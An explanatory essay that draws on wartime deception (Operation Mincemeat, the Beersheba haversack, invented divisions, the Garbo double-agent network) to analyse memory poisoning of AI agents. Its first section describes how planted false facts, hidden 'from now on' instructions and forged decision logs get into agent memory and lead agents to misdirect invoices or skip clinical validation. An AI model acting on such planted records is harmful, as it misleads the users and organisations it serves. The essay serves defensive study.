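# Lessons from wartime deception for AI agents that act on stored records

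## What planted records are and how an AI agent's memory works

A planted record is a false document, report or stored entry that someone puts where a target will keep it and later act on it. In war, an intelligence office files a false report and a general relies on it months later. The same can happen to an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model (a system trained to read and produce text) to plan and to act through tools such as email or a payment service. The agent saves a false note and, weeks later, pays the wrong account because of it. In both cases the deceiver is usually gone by the time anyone acts, and the damage comes from an ordinary-looking item in the target's own files.

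Armies planted records on each other in both world wars, and security researchers have recently shown that attackers can do the same to AI agents that keep a memory between tasks. Intelligence services defended against false documents by asking where a report came from, comparing it with others, limiting who could see what, and rechecking the file when something in it turned out to be wrong. How much of this applies to software depends on how similar the two settings are.

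### Deception through records

Military deception aims to influence an enemy commander's decisions, such as whether to move troops or leave them where they are. The deceiver tries to shape the commander's beliefs because those beliefs lead to orders. Some methods, such as camouflage nets, dummy tanks and lorries driving in circles, fool an observer's eyes and ears. They work until inspection exposes them.

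A deception that works through records puts the falsehood in writing, or in speech that somebody will write down. The target's clerks copy it, index it and keep it to compare with later material, so it can still mislead after the deceiver has stopped. The line between this and physical deception is not sharp, since a pilot who sees a dummy tank also writes a report. They differ in whether the target decides what to believe by examining the object in the field or a document about it.

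A record's channel is the route by which it reaches its reader, such as a spy's radio, a captured briefcase, a web page or a tool's output. One wartime channel was the double agent, a person the enemy believes to be its spy but who works for the other side. Deceivers often targeted the order of battle, an army's running file of opposing units, their strength and their location. A notional unit is a military unit that exists only on paper and in the enemy's files.

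### The path of a report in wartime

The US War Department's *Intelligence Procedure in Aviation Units* (1940), a field manual for air staffs, describes in detail how a staff gets from a report to a decision. As doctrine, it shows only what staffs were supposed to do. It is also American, while the Allies' deceptions mostly had German readers, but the stages it describes are general enough to apply to them too.

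Collection starts with the commander, who picks the questions that matter most for the mission. The intelligence officer turns these into orders for reconnaissance crews and other collectors. The collectors also report anything else they learn, even if it seems unimportant to them.

The officer then records each item before judging it, entering it at once in a journal in order of arrival. Nobody should alter an original entry, though later entries may supplement it. The officer also sorts items by subject on a work sheet, which is only a memorandum pad, and strikes out what is obsolete. Information of no present interest, which can include a planted record, goes into an indexed file because it may become invaluable if the situation changes. It can stay there for a long time until someone plans an operation that needs it, and the officer then issues it in a special report.

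To evaluate an item, the officer judges whether the source is credible, whether the item is accurate, and whether it is important and to whom. Credibility depends on the source's past reports and on whether the source could have learned this at that distance and in that visibility. The officer checks accuracy against the information the office already has. The officer then works out what the item means, lists the enemy's possible courses of action and eliminates those that the facts rule out. The commander receives the result as a written or oral estimate of the situation and decides what to do.

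The test of accuracy is the one a patient deceiver can exploit. Corroboration, or support from a second source, counts only as far as the sources are independent. Under the War Department's procedure, the officer compares each new report with information received earlier. That information may include a record planted last month, and if the new report comes from the same deceiver, the two will agree.

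### How agent memory works

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works only from its training and whatever fits in its context window, the text it reads before it responds. Agent memory is a store that an AI agent writes to in one session and retrieves from in later ones.

In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the working of an agent's memory into formation (turning events into candidate entries), evolution (merging, correcting or discarding entries) and retrieval. They write the choice of action as *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where the agent's policy π picks an action *a* based on its current observation *o*, what it has retrieved from memory *m*, and the task *Q*. A planted record enters through *m*, so it can change *a* even when nobody has tampered with the observation or the task.

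Memory stores hold different kinds of content. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts (a user's preferences, a company's policies), experiences (past tasks and how they turned out) and procedures (lists of steps to reuse). Some AI agents also log their own reasoning. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) treats these decision logs as a separate store because an AI agent uses them as evidence of work it has already done.

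Dash and colleagues also list four occasions when an AI agent writes to its memory. It may read text that explicitly instructs it to remember something. It may follow the operator's standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. The software may compress a session that has grown too long into a summary. Or the agent may finish a task and turn the steps it took into a procedure. The text determines what is stored on the first occasion, while the model's judgement plays a part on the other three.

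Most systems rewrite what they save. *MemFactory* (2026) describes a design in which an extractor breaks the session into separate entries, and an updater compares each with the existing ones and then adds, deletes, updates or does nothing. Other systems never overwrite stored entries. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026) describes a version of Mem0, an open-source memory system, in which a small model reads each batch of new messages together with the ten most recent messages and ten related older memories, then writes new, self-contained memories and appends them to the store. The first design resembles the officer's work sheet and the second resembles the journal, except that Mem0's entries are a model's paraphrase.

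*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. A summary may also drop the words "according to the sender". Laundering is making a record of untrusted origin look trusted through summary, repetition or a trusted go-between.

Retrieval usually uses similarity search. A model converts each entry into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that texts on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. It converts the new request **q** the same way. The software then scores each entry **e**, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, **q**·**e** / (|**q**||**e**|), and returns the *k* entries with the highest scores. The Mem0 version above adds a score for shared keywords and a bonus for matching names. All of these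 measure whether two texts concern the same thing, so a false note about a supplier's bank details scores as high for the request "pay the supplier" as the true one does, and may score higher if the attacker worded it with that request in mind.

Finally, the AI agent acts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which every session opens with a fresh context window. The software places the retrieved entries before the user's request, the AI agent does the task with its tools, and the memory system then processes a record of the session for storage. For an attacker, the steps that matter are therefore writing, retrieval and action, in that order. At the last step, the model reads instructions, data and old memories as one run of text, and Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, the recorded origin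 and handling of a record. One remedy is origin binding, which fixes a record's trust level when it is written, based on the channel it came through, so that later rewriting cannot raise it.

### Memory poisoning and its neighbours

Memory poisoning is getting a false or hostile record into an AI agent's memory so that it steers later behaviour. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides success into three parts: the meaning of the record must survive writing, a later query must retrieve it, and the AI agent must use it instead of ignoring it or preferring other evidence. For a single later task the chances multiply:

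P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system saves the record nine times in ten, that the search returns it for half of the later tasks it is relevant to, and that the AI agent acts on it in a quarter of those. The chance of harm on any one relevant task is then about 11%. Over ten such tasks, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 66%, assuming retrieval and use on each task are independent of the others, which in practice they will not quite be. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended result occurs, therefore needs a stated starting point. A rate that counts only trials where the record was already in memory will be higher than one that counts every attempt.

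Memory poisoning is easy to confuse with an older attack, the poisoning of training data, in which an attacker tampers with the text from which a model learns. That changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Nobody can read the effect there as a sentence, and every copy of the model carries it. Memory poisoning doesn't change the weights. In the common text-based systems, the false record is a line in a store that an investigator can find, read and delete.

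The other related attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that the AI agent reads while working. The instruction normally lasts only for that session, so the attacker has to get it in front of the agent again each time. Dash and colleagues say that memory poisoning "requires only one successful write". Both attacks can start the same way. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice. An agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. A monitor that examines one exchange at a time cannot link the email to a later misdirected invoice.

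### Three kinds of planted entry

The simplest planted entry is a false fact with no command in it, such as a wrong account number or a policy the company never adopted. The attacker only has to make it resemble what the AI agent has standing instructions to save. A filter that looks for suspicious wording won't catch it, because a true note would be worded the same way.

A hidden instruction may directly tell an AI agent to save something to memory, with phrases such as "from now on", or it may have no effect until the user gives a routine "yes". Filters are more likely to catch a hidden instruction than a false fact, at least at the point of entry. Once a memory system rewrites the instruction as "the user prefers invoices sent to this address", it becomes a false fact about the user.

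A forged log is a record of work the AI agent never did. Karamchandani and colleagues describe an AI agent that validates patient data before importing it into a clinical database. Their forged entries imitate the AI agent's own decision logs and record the checks as already completed by an earlier system. Further entries cite the first ones as precedent, creating an apparent track record. The AI agent skips the validation because its own records show it as done. The forgery need not contain any false statement about a patient. Their attacker can already write into the store through a compromised plugin, a shared memory or an insider. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who can only leave material where the AI agent will read it. They show that this outsider can still attempt a related trick, a made-up account of a past success.

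The plain false fact is the closest match to the wartime cases. Planted papers and spies' messages mostly described units, places, dates and intentions, and the enemy staff drew the conclusion themselves. Hidden instructions have no good wartime counterpart. An officer who reads in a captured letter that troops should march north does not feel bound to march, but a language model separates what it reads from what it has been told to do much less firmly. The forged log is a partial match. An enemy could seldom write in a staff's own journal, but a double agent came close, because the deceived service filed the reports as its own spy's work and could treat each one as a reason to trust the next.

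### Limits of the comparison

A wartime file was only one influence on a decision, and often a weak one. The US War Department's *Critical Analysis of German Operational Intelligence Part II* (1946) describes field intelligence officers who had to submit their views to the operations officer or chief of staff, so the picture of the enemy often differed from one headquarters to the next. Many divisions kept their own folders on enemy units and preferred them to those that higher authority sent. The office that studied the western Allies reported to both the armed forces high command and the army's general staff. Its eastern counterpart eventually compiled a fairly reliable Soviet order of battle, which the high command used poorly and Hitler did not much believe. The study comes from the winning side and rests partly on German claims that its compilers could not check. Even so, it gives reason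 not to assume that a record in the file influenced the commander's decision. Clerks could accept a planted report without it changing any decision, or a commander could do what the deceiver wanted for some other reason.

Doubt and rivalry made staffs more likely to reject false reports, but also true ones. A staff that distrusts its own files will produce many false alarms, in which a genuine record is treated as planted. Staffs also had time, often days or weeks, to notice that a paper did not fit. An AI agent can go from retrieving a record to making a payment in seconds, with no colleague to spot a mistake. Services also used compartmentation, dividing information and access so that one breach does not expose or corrupt the rest. An AI agent that handles a person's bank, travel and office messages may keep all of it in a single memory.

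In other respects, software is easier to study. Operators can log every write, while a historian has to work from whatever papers survived. Yang and colleagues identify the entries that carry a false record by comparing copies of the memory from before and after the session in which it arrives. They can also rerun the same tasks with a different memory system or model, which a historian cannot do with a campaign. Their single-domain tests contain 802 task sessions, or about 4,000 across the five memory systems they compare. However, the tasks are sandboxed, and another language model judges whether a planted record has survived in memory.

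Attackers can also test planted text before using it. Yang and colleagues had a language model revise the text over repeated trial runs in a separate test environment, keeping the versions that worked best, before they used it on the real target. A wartime deceiver had one enemy and usually one attempt, with only scattered hints of how it was going.

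## Single planted documents: the haversack of 1917 and Operation Mincemeat

A staff that gets hold of one enemy paper has less to judge it by than a staff that reads a spy's regular reports. The paper has no track record, and the person who carried it is usually dead or gone. British officers exploited this by planting a haversack in Palestine in 1917, a map in Egypt in 1942, and a briefcase in Spain in 1943. The briefcase, used in Operation Mincemeat, is the best case for studying how a staff checks a document, because the German evaluation survives.

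The Allies decided in January 1943 to invade Sicily. It was the obvious next step after Tunisia, and they could not hide the build-up. Mincemeat was an attempt to make the Germans expect the landings somewhere else. Zabecki (2023) points out in *Operation Mincemeat* that this was risky, because if the German high command recognised the papers as false, it could take them as proof that the Allies were going to Sicily.

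### The letters and the personal papers

Charles Cholmondeley of MI5, the British security service, and Ewen Montagu of naval intelligence obtained the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless Welshman who had died from eating rat poison. They dressed him as Major William Martin of the Royal Marines, a courier lost in an air crash at sea.

The main document in his briefcase was a personal letter from Lieutenant General Sir Archibald Nye, vice chief of the Imperial General Staff, to General Sir Harold Alexander in North Africa. Earlier drafts had sounded unnatural, so Nye wrote it himself. Among gossip about medals and a Guards appointment, he mentioned that the chiefs of staff were reinforcing the 5th Division for a landing near Cape Araxos and the 56th Division for one at Kalamata, both in southern Greece. He also named Sicily and the Dodecanese islands as cover targets, places the Allies would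 only pretend to threaten.

Nye left out the target of a second attack, in the western Mediterranean. The Germans had to infer it from another letter, in which Lord Louis Mountbatten, the chief of Combined Operations, introduced Martin to the naval commander in the Mediterranean and made a clumsy joke about sardines. Montagu included the joke so that a German reader would think of Sardinia.

Naming Sicily as the cover target pointed the Germans away from it and gave anyone who believed the letter a reason to discount later true reports. Montagu reasoned that the Germans might take an accurate leak about Sicily for part of the deception. The letters also used Husky, the real code name for the invasion of Sicily, for the Greek landings, so a genuine mention of Husky would have pointed a German analyst to Greece.

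The personal papers made the major seem real. They included a photograph of a fiancée called Pam, two love letters from her, a receipt for an engagement ring at £53 10s 6d, a pompous letter from his father and a demand from Lloyds Bank over an overdraft. Theatre ticket stubs and a club bill placed him in London from 18 to 24 April, although the body had left Scotland by submarine on 19 April. The items agreed with each other only because the same small team had assembled them.

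### The route through Spain

The planners chose Huelva, on Spain's southern coast, because Adolf Clauss worked there. Clauss was an efficient officer of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, and had good contacts among Spanish officials. Spain was neutral, but its authorities often passed material to the Germans. The British had learned that this happened from a real air crash off Cádiz in September 1942, although the Germans dismissed the genuine notebook they copied.

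The submarine's crew put the body into the water early on 30 April, and a fisherman found it that morning. Two Spanish doctors examined it the next day. According to the National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies*, the planners had argued at length about how thorough an autopsy would be and whether it would reveal the poison. At the examination, the British vice-consul, Francis Haselden, suggested that the doctors stop for lunch because of the heat and the smell. They agreed, and certified death by drowning. The Spanish buried the major on 2 May.

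The briefcase took longer because the Spanish navy would not give it to Clauss. Meanwhile Haselden and Alan Hillgarth, the naval attaché in Madrid, exchanged scripted cables about how urgently London wanted it back, using a cipher that the British knew the Germans could read. The case went to Cádiz and then to Madrid, where Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, a senior Abwehr officer, asked the head of the service to put pressure on the Spanish. Spanish technicians then wound each damp letter round a thin probe and drew it out under the flap without breaking the seal. They dried and photographed the letters, soaked them in salt water for a day and slid them back into their envelopes. The Germans had the text on 8 May, three days before Hillgarth received the briefcase.

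In London, technicians found that an eyelash the planners had put in one of the letters was gone. Somebody had folded the paper more than once, damaging the fibres, and as the wet sheets dried they curled back into the roll that the probe had given them. So the British knew that somebody had read the letters. They learned that the contents had convinced the Germans when codebreakers read a German signal on 14 May warning of an invasion in the Balkans. To keep the Germans confident, the British then sent Haselden another cable that the Germans could decipher, saying that nobody had opened the envelopes.

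### Von Roenne's assessment of 11 May

Lieutenant Colonel Alexis von Roenne, the leading analyst at Foreign Armies West, the German office that studied the western Allies, signed the first full assessment of the letters on 11 May and addressed it to the high command's operations staff. He later accepted many notional units as real, too. Ben Macintyre goes through the assessment in his book *Operation Mincemeat* (2010), in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026).

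Von Roenne began with the courier, whom he took to be an experienced specialist in amphibious operations. He then set out the plan as the British had written it, with landings at Kalamata and Cape Araxos in the east and an unnamed operation in the west. He inferred from the sardine joke that the western target was Sardinia. Mountbatten's request to have Martin back after the operation seemed to him to support this, because it suggested a small commando raid on an island. He reported that Sicily was the cover target.

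Next he worked out the timing. Two brigades of the 56th Division were still fighting at Enfidaville in Tunisia and would have to rest before they embarked, so he thought Germany had at least two or three weeks to reinforce the Greek coast. This was sound staff work based on what his office already knew. But it tested only whether the plan was feasible, and the British had chosen real divisions that could plausibly carry it out.

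He then asked whether the British would change their plans. He wrote that they knew the Spanish had held the papers but perhaps did not know the Germans had seen them, and that an officer of the Madrid station had personally inspected the resealed envelopes. He proposed that Germany pretend to be worried about Sicily to reassure the British. He also advised telling as few people as possible about the find, which was ordinary security but also meant that fewer people could raise objections.

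Von Roenne judged that the circumstances of the discovery, together with the form and contents of the letters, were "absolutely convincing proof" that the letters were reliable. The British had arranged all of these. Foreign Armies West normally distrusted Abwehr material that no other source supported, and this material came from the Abwehr alone. Von Roenne knew only what Madrid had told him, and Madrid had learned part of that from Clauss. A report on a further meeting with a Spanish contact on 10 May had not yet reached Berlin.

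The table sets out the checks open to the Germans. The last column is a judgement from what is now known about the operation.

| Check | Made by 11 May? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the named divisions with the order of battle | Yes | Passed, because the divisions were real |
| Inspect the resealed envelopes | Yes | Showed only that the Spanish had resealed them neatly |
| Test the paper and ink | No; the Germans had the originals for about an hour | Probably passed, because a real general wrote the main letter |
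| Examine the body | No | The best chance of exposure, because the man had been dead for three months |
| Look for the crashed aircraft | No | No wreck, but a wreck at sea is easy to miss |
| Find support outside the Abwehr | No | Mixed, because other planted signs also pointed to Greece |

The Germans inspected the envelopes closely to find out whether the British would notice that they had been opened, but nobody put as much effort into checking whether the British had wanted them opened.

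Some people on the Axis side disagreed. Benito Mussolini thought Sicily the likeliest target, and the Italian intelligence services never wholly accepted the deception. Macintyre also suggests that von Roenne may not have believed the letters "for an instant", because he loathed Hitler and wanted to damage the war effort. This is conjecture. It would explain his uncharacteristic certainty, but so would haste, or pleasure at a find that fitted what his superiors already thought.

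### What each handler stood to gain

Several people handled the letters before they reached Hitler, and nearly all of them stood to gain if the letters were real. Clauss had a reputation to protect as the man in Huelva. Kühlenthal, whom Macintyre describes as a Jew among anti-Semitic killers, was safer with each success, and he carried the documents to Germany himself. Abwehr stations abroad competed with each other, and the service often rewarded its officers for how much intelligence they produced, with little checking of its quality.

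Foreign Armies West, by contrast, feared losing more troops to the war in the Soviet Union, so it tended to pass on high estimates of Allied strength and ambition in the Mediterranean. Officers around Hitler had little to gain by telling him that his worries about the Balkans were mistaken. All of these people could protect their interests without lying, by not asking questions whose answers could hurt them. The next reader could then mistake their silence for a sign that they had checked.

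### Magruder's principle and the Balkans

The British benefited here from what deception planners call Magruder's principle, that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already has than to create a new one. It is named after John Bankhead Magruder, a Confederate general who faced a much larger Union army at Yorktown in 1862. He persuaded its cautious commander, George McClellan, that the Confederates were far stronger than they were, which McClellan was ready to believe.

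The odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why this works:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the paper is if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officers both put this ratio at 4. The officer who already gave a landing in Greece a 60% chance (odds of 1.5) moves to odds of 6, or about 86%. The officer who began at 10% reaches only about 31%, and would probably want to know more about the corpse. A paper that fits what its reader already believes therefore needs less evidence behind it and attracts less scrutiny.

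Even before he saw the letters, Hitler feared for the Balkans, which supplied Germany with oil, copper, bauxite and chrome. The British knew this because they had been reading the Abwehr's main cipher since December 1941, and their deception staff in Cairo had already mounted two operations to exploit this fear. In a record of his meeting with Hitler on 14 May, Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz noted that Hitler disagreed with Mussolini about Sicily and thought the captured order "confirms the assumption" that the attacks would fall mainly on Sardinia and the Peloponnese.

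### Troop movements and the dispute over credit

Between 9 March and 10 July 1943, the number of German divisions in the Balkans rose from eight to eighteen, and in Greece from one to eight. Sardinia and Corsica each received one division. When the Allies landed on Sicily on 10 July, they met two German divisions and an Italian garrison.

The count behind these figures begins two months before the Germans had the letters, although popular accounts often set the figures beside the story of the body. Some German moves fit Mincemeat better. After reading the letters, Hitler ordered the 1st Panzer Division from France to Salonika in Greece, and British codebreakers read the order on 21 May. The German navy moved torpedo boats from Sicily to the Greek islands. Four hours after the landings began, twenty-one aircraft left Sicily to reinforce Sardinia, and in late July Hitler sent Erwin Rommel to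 Salonika to prepare its defence.

Even these moves had more than one cause. Mincemeat was a small part of Operation Barclay, the Allied deception plan for the whole Mediterranean. Barclay's planners invented a Twelfth Army in Egypt, with fictitious divisions, that was supposed to land in Greece. They recruited Greek interpreters, collected Greek maps and currency, and set out dummy landing craft and aircraft in Libya where German reconnaissance would photograph them. These preparations would have pointed to Greece even without Nye's letter, and they made it look as if more forces were ready for the attack the letter described.

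Historians disagree about how much credit Mincemeat deserves. According to the University of Toronto's *Deathly Deception*, a summary of Denis Smyth's archival study, the German leaders came to "swallow Mincemeat whole". Smyth also argues that Hitler called off his offensive at Kursk on 13 July partly because he still expected a landing in the Balkans. Michael Howard, who wrote the official history of British deception, called Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war, but thought that both it and Barclay mattered less to the Sicilian campaign than Hitler's obsession with the Balkans. Jon Latimer adds that Hitler distrusted the Italians and did not want to risk German troops on an island beside an ally who might surrender.

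Macintyre considers the exact effect impossible to calculate. He notes that the British had expected 10,000 casualties in the first week and suffered about a seventh of that, and that a campaign planned for ninety days took thirty-eight. Overly pessimistic forecasts would produce the same gap between forecast and result. There is very good evidence that the Germans believed the letters, but much weaker evidence about what they would have done without them. Most likely, the letters strengthened Hitler's commitment to a deployment he was already inclined to make.

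### The haversack at Beersheba

Twenty-six years earlier, the British had used the same trick against the Ottoman army and its German commanders in Palestine. After two failed assaults on Gaza, General Sir Edmund Allenby planned to strike inland at Beersheba instead. Before the attack, a British rider let an Ottoman patrol chase him and dropped a haversack. According to the Military Intelligence Museum, it contained papers showing Gaza as the main target and Beersheba as a diversion, information on a cipher, personal letters and £20, a large enough sum that the loss would seem accidental.

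For decades the credit for the haversack ruse went to Major Richard Meinertzhagen, who claimed to have planned it and made the ride himself. Brian Garfield's book *The Meinertzhagen Mystery* (2007) argued that almost everything Meinertzhagen claimed was false. Childs (2023), in *Beersheba and the Art of Deception*, accepts this and names James Belgrave as the author of the plan and Captain Arthur Neate as the probable rider. However, contributors to a forum thread opened by michaeldr (2018), *J D Belgrave DSO RA*, found that Garfield had identified the wrong J. D. Belgrave, an airman who died in the war. They settled on John Dalrymple Belgrave, an artillery officer who served at Allenby's headquarters from 2 August to 6 September 1917. The evidence for him is circumstantial but strong.

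The date is also uncertain. Neate dated his ride to 12 September, but the museum gives 10 October. A 1956 letter to The Spectator, which the forum's contributors attribute to Neate, may explain the discrepancy, because its writer recalled two bags. The second held minutes of a conference, a map of movements towards the coast, a chatty letter from a naval friend and a memorandum that described the country around Beersheba as unsuitable for mounted troops. The writer still called the first bag Meinertzhagen's, so the letter alone does not establish who dropped it. Meinertzhagen's diaries left historians with a false record, and Noone (2018) remarks in *The Modernization of Intelligence in WWI* that the biggest deception may have been his own, after the war.

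Colonel Hussein Husni, chief of staff of the Ottoman Seventh Army, left a rare account from the receiving side, describing how his colleagues argued over the papers. A contributor transcribed the passage in a thread begun by stevenbecker (2018), *German officer 3rd Corps at Beersheba Oct 1917*. Husni's patrol found the papers after a British motor car had hurried away, which matches neither story of a rider. The German general Friedrich Kress von Kressenstein suspected that the British might have dropped them deliberately. He was still inclined to believe the papers, because he had always expected an attack on Gaza and doubted that the British would send false information in this way. Most of the others wondered to the end whether it was a trap, and somebody objected that Meinertzhagen was not an English name.

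Kress later denied that the papers had fooled him, but his dispositions suggest otherwise. He kept most of his reserves at Gaza and in the centre and sent one brigade to Beersheba. Two days before the attack on 31 October, the Turkish high command expected about two divisions at Beersheba and the main blow at Gaza, but the British had moved six divisions to Beersheba. The haversack does not fully explain this error. The commanders already expected an attack at Gaza, as the British knew from reading enemy messages, and the British also shelled Gaza for days, sent false wireless traffic and moved their troops by night. Childs considers the haversack's effect doubtful.

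The part of the plan involving Cyprus failed completely. The British staged preparations there for a landing in Syria, but on 17 October an Ottoman aircraft flew over the island and saw no sign of a large force. The Ottomans had no comparable way to check Allenby's intentions.

### The map at Alam Halfa

In August 1942, before Rommel's attack at Alam Halfa in Egypt, the British left a wrecked scout car in a minefield facing the German 90th Light Division. The car held a corpse with a map that supposedly showed the British minefields. In the usual telling, the Germans trusted the map, sent their tanks along the route that looked safe on it, and drove them into soft sand.

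The tanks did run into trouble, but the map is only one possible reason. The southern part of the front was difficult to cross whichever map a driver used. Rommel was also short of fuel and attacking well-prepared positions, which would explain his defeat even without the forgery. To show that the map mattered, a historian would need evidence that German planners changed their route because of it, not just that tanks got bogged down. A map is easier to test than a letter about strategy, since a patrol can drive part of the route before the tanks follow.

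### What nobody could have found in the papers

Nye wrote the letter himself, so a handwriting expert would have correctly concluded that it was his. Nothing on the page showed that he wrote it to deceive. Most of the detail was true or harmless, including the divisions, the commanders and the complaints about medals. The false part was a statement about the future, which nobody could check until the landings came.

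A reader also could not tell from the letter how it had reached him. Nothing in the text showed that Montagu and Cholmondeley had picked Huelva because Clauss worked there, or that the anxious cables followed a script. Nye had no reason to tell Alexander what he already knew, so the missing western objective looked like ordinary discretion, and von Roenne supplied the objective himself.

Husni's colleagues faced the same difficulty when they asked how they could prove that the pocket book was genuine. They could not have proved it from the pocket book itself. On 25 October Ottoman intelligence noticed that many of the British camps near Gaza were empty. Evidence of that kind could have exposed the papers, but the high command still expected the main attack at Gaza.

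## False files built up over years: invented armies and the double agents

The letters in the Mincemeat briefcase had to convince their readers within days, but an order of battle is built up entry by entry over years, so no single entry has to be very persuasive. From 1942 the British gradually planted invented divisions in German files. By May 1944 German intelligence believed the Allies had 79 divisions in Britain, when they had 52.

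### How A Force invented a division

Dudley Clarke, who ran a British deception unit in Cairo called A Force, began in 1941 with one invented brigade of parachute troops, the 1st Special Air Service Brigade, because he knew the Italians feared airborne attacks behind their lines. In March 1942, with the British on the defensive west of Tobruk in Libya, he began Operation Cascade to make the whole army in the Middle East look larger than it was. According to History of War's *Operation Cascade (1942)*, his task was to invent three armoured and eleven infantry divisions.

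Clarke's staff gave each notional division a history, an insignia and an order of battle, and mapped the route by which it had supposedly travelled to the Middle East. When the division was supposed to have arrived, they provided camps and training areas, and special signals units sent the radio traffic that a real division would have sent. Double agents in Egypt reported on it. In July 1942 the British captured Rommel's radio interception unit and confirmed that the enemy could read the code used by the American military attaché in Cairo. At their request, he kept using it to send false reports. A German clerk might therefore come across the same division in a spy's letter, an intercepted signal and an attaché's telegram.

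Documents captured after the second battle of El Alamein, in the autumn of 1942, showed that the Germans had listed many of these units among the British forces. Rommel had believed the British were 40 to 45% stronger than they were. History of War suggests that this helps explain why he always insisted that superior numbers had beaten him. But the British did heavily outnumber him at El Alamein, so he would have had grounds for saying this even without the deception.

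In February 1944 Plan Wantage replaced Cascade, with 26 false divisions in the Mediterranean. The Germans accepted 21 of them and overestimated Allied strength there by about a quarter of a million men. These figures are consistent, since they imply a plausible 12,000 or so men per false division. They are harder to reconcile with the common claim that the Allies had about 44 real divisions in the theatre in 1944 and the Germans believed they had some 70. The difference is 26, the number of divisions the British invented, but if 44 is right, adding the 21 the Germans accepted gives only about 65. Either the 70 is the total the planners were aiming for, or it includes a few mistakes the Germans made without help.

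Clarke reused his units. He put the parachute brigade of 1941 into a notional 4th Airborne Division under Cascade, and it went on misleading Axis commanders until the end of the war. Reuse saved work and exploited the way such files are kept. A clerk can add a unit based on one sighting, but to remove it he needs evidence that it isn't there, and silence may only mean that the unit is resting or has good radio discipline. Removing a real division is also more dangerous than keeping a false one.

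A doubtful entry could stay in German records for months. In March 1944 Foreign Armies West received an unconfirmed report of five Canadian infantry and three armoured divisions in England, where there were actually three Canadian divisions in total. The Canadian Army Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1951), based on captured German documents, finds the same error on the situation maps of 28 May and 6 June. The Germans had definitely identified only the three real divisions. They listed two more as tentatively identified, two as "believed to be" Canadian, and one with a question mark and no known location. More than two months after the report, they had neither confirmed the other five nor taken them off the map.

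### Garbo and the Double-Cross System

By August 1940 MI5 controlled every German spy in Britain. It had captured them or accepted their surrender, and the Abwehr had made this easier by telling new arrivals to contact spies whom MI5 had already turned. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX or "double cross", coordinated what the spies could report. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) explains that the committee chose to build up the most trusted spies and hold them ready for one large deception at a critical moment, rather than use them for small tactical tricks.

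The most successful double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British codenamed Garbo. He offered to spy for Britain in 1941 and was turned away three times. He then persuaded the Abwehr to send him to England, but went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports from a guidebook, reference works and magazines. MI5's *Agent GARBO* records one mistake that his German controllers evidently did not recognise, a claim that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine". In nine months he sent 39 invented reports, including one about a nonexistent convoy from Liverpool to Malta.

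MI5 brought the double agent Juan Pujol to London in April 1942 and paired him with Tomás Harris, a Spanish-speaking officer. Together they invented a network that grew to 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow, a talkative American sergeant and a group of Welsh fascists in Swansea. They wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words, and from August 1943 sent most reports by radio. German intelligence in Spain had so much to read that it made no further attempt to get spies into Britain.

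The sub-agents also protected Garbo's reputation. If the Germans caught a false statement, he could blame the sub-agent who had supposedly supplied it and drop him. If real events made a sub-agent awkward to keep, the British could invent a fatal illness or an MI5 arrest for him. The network therefore lost one invented person when it made an error, and Garbo's standing with the Germans rose with every success.

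Garbo earned most of that credit with true reports. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, a sub-agent on the Clyde described a convoy leaving port in Mediterranean camouflage. The British had the letter postmarked well before the landings but timed it to arrive too late. The Germans replied that "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent".

The Abwehr should have been less impressed by Garbo's accurate but late letter about the convoy. The odds form of Bayes' rule applies to spies as well as to documents. A report is evidence that a spy is genuine only if a genuine spy is more likely to send it than a controlled one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine spy's news of a convoy arrives too late four times in five, and that MI5 would arrange the same result equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the letter does not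 change the odds. Now suppose that a genuine spy gets a warning through in time to sink ships once in five attempts, and that the British would allow this once in a hundred. A timely warning would then multiply the odds that the spy is genuine by 20. The Abwehr credited Garbo for accuracy, which his controllers could easily supply. A better test was whether his reports had ever led to British losses.

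By 1944 a second double agent had almost as good a reputation with the Germans. Roman Garby-Czerniawski, codenamed Brutus, was a Polish air force officer whom the Germans had captured, recruited and sent to England, where he went straight to MI5. His supposed work as a liaison officer explained how he could visit headquarters and describe what he saw there.

### Reading the German reply

The British could often check whether the Germans believed their false reports, while most deceivers have to guess. The Abwehr's Madrid station radioed Garbo's reports to Berlin, enciphered on the Enigma machine, and codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the messages. Tavares calls the result a "closed loop" in which the British planted a report, read what the Germans made of it, and wrote the next one accordingly.

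Decrypted German messages had helped the British find Garbo, whose real name was Juan Pujol. Before he worked for MI5, the decrypts showed that Berlin increasingly trusted a spy "in England" whom the British could not identify, and that U-boat command was preparing to attack a Malta convoy that did not exist. When Pujol produced his own copy of the convoy message, the British could match it to the decrypts and identify him as the spy.

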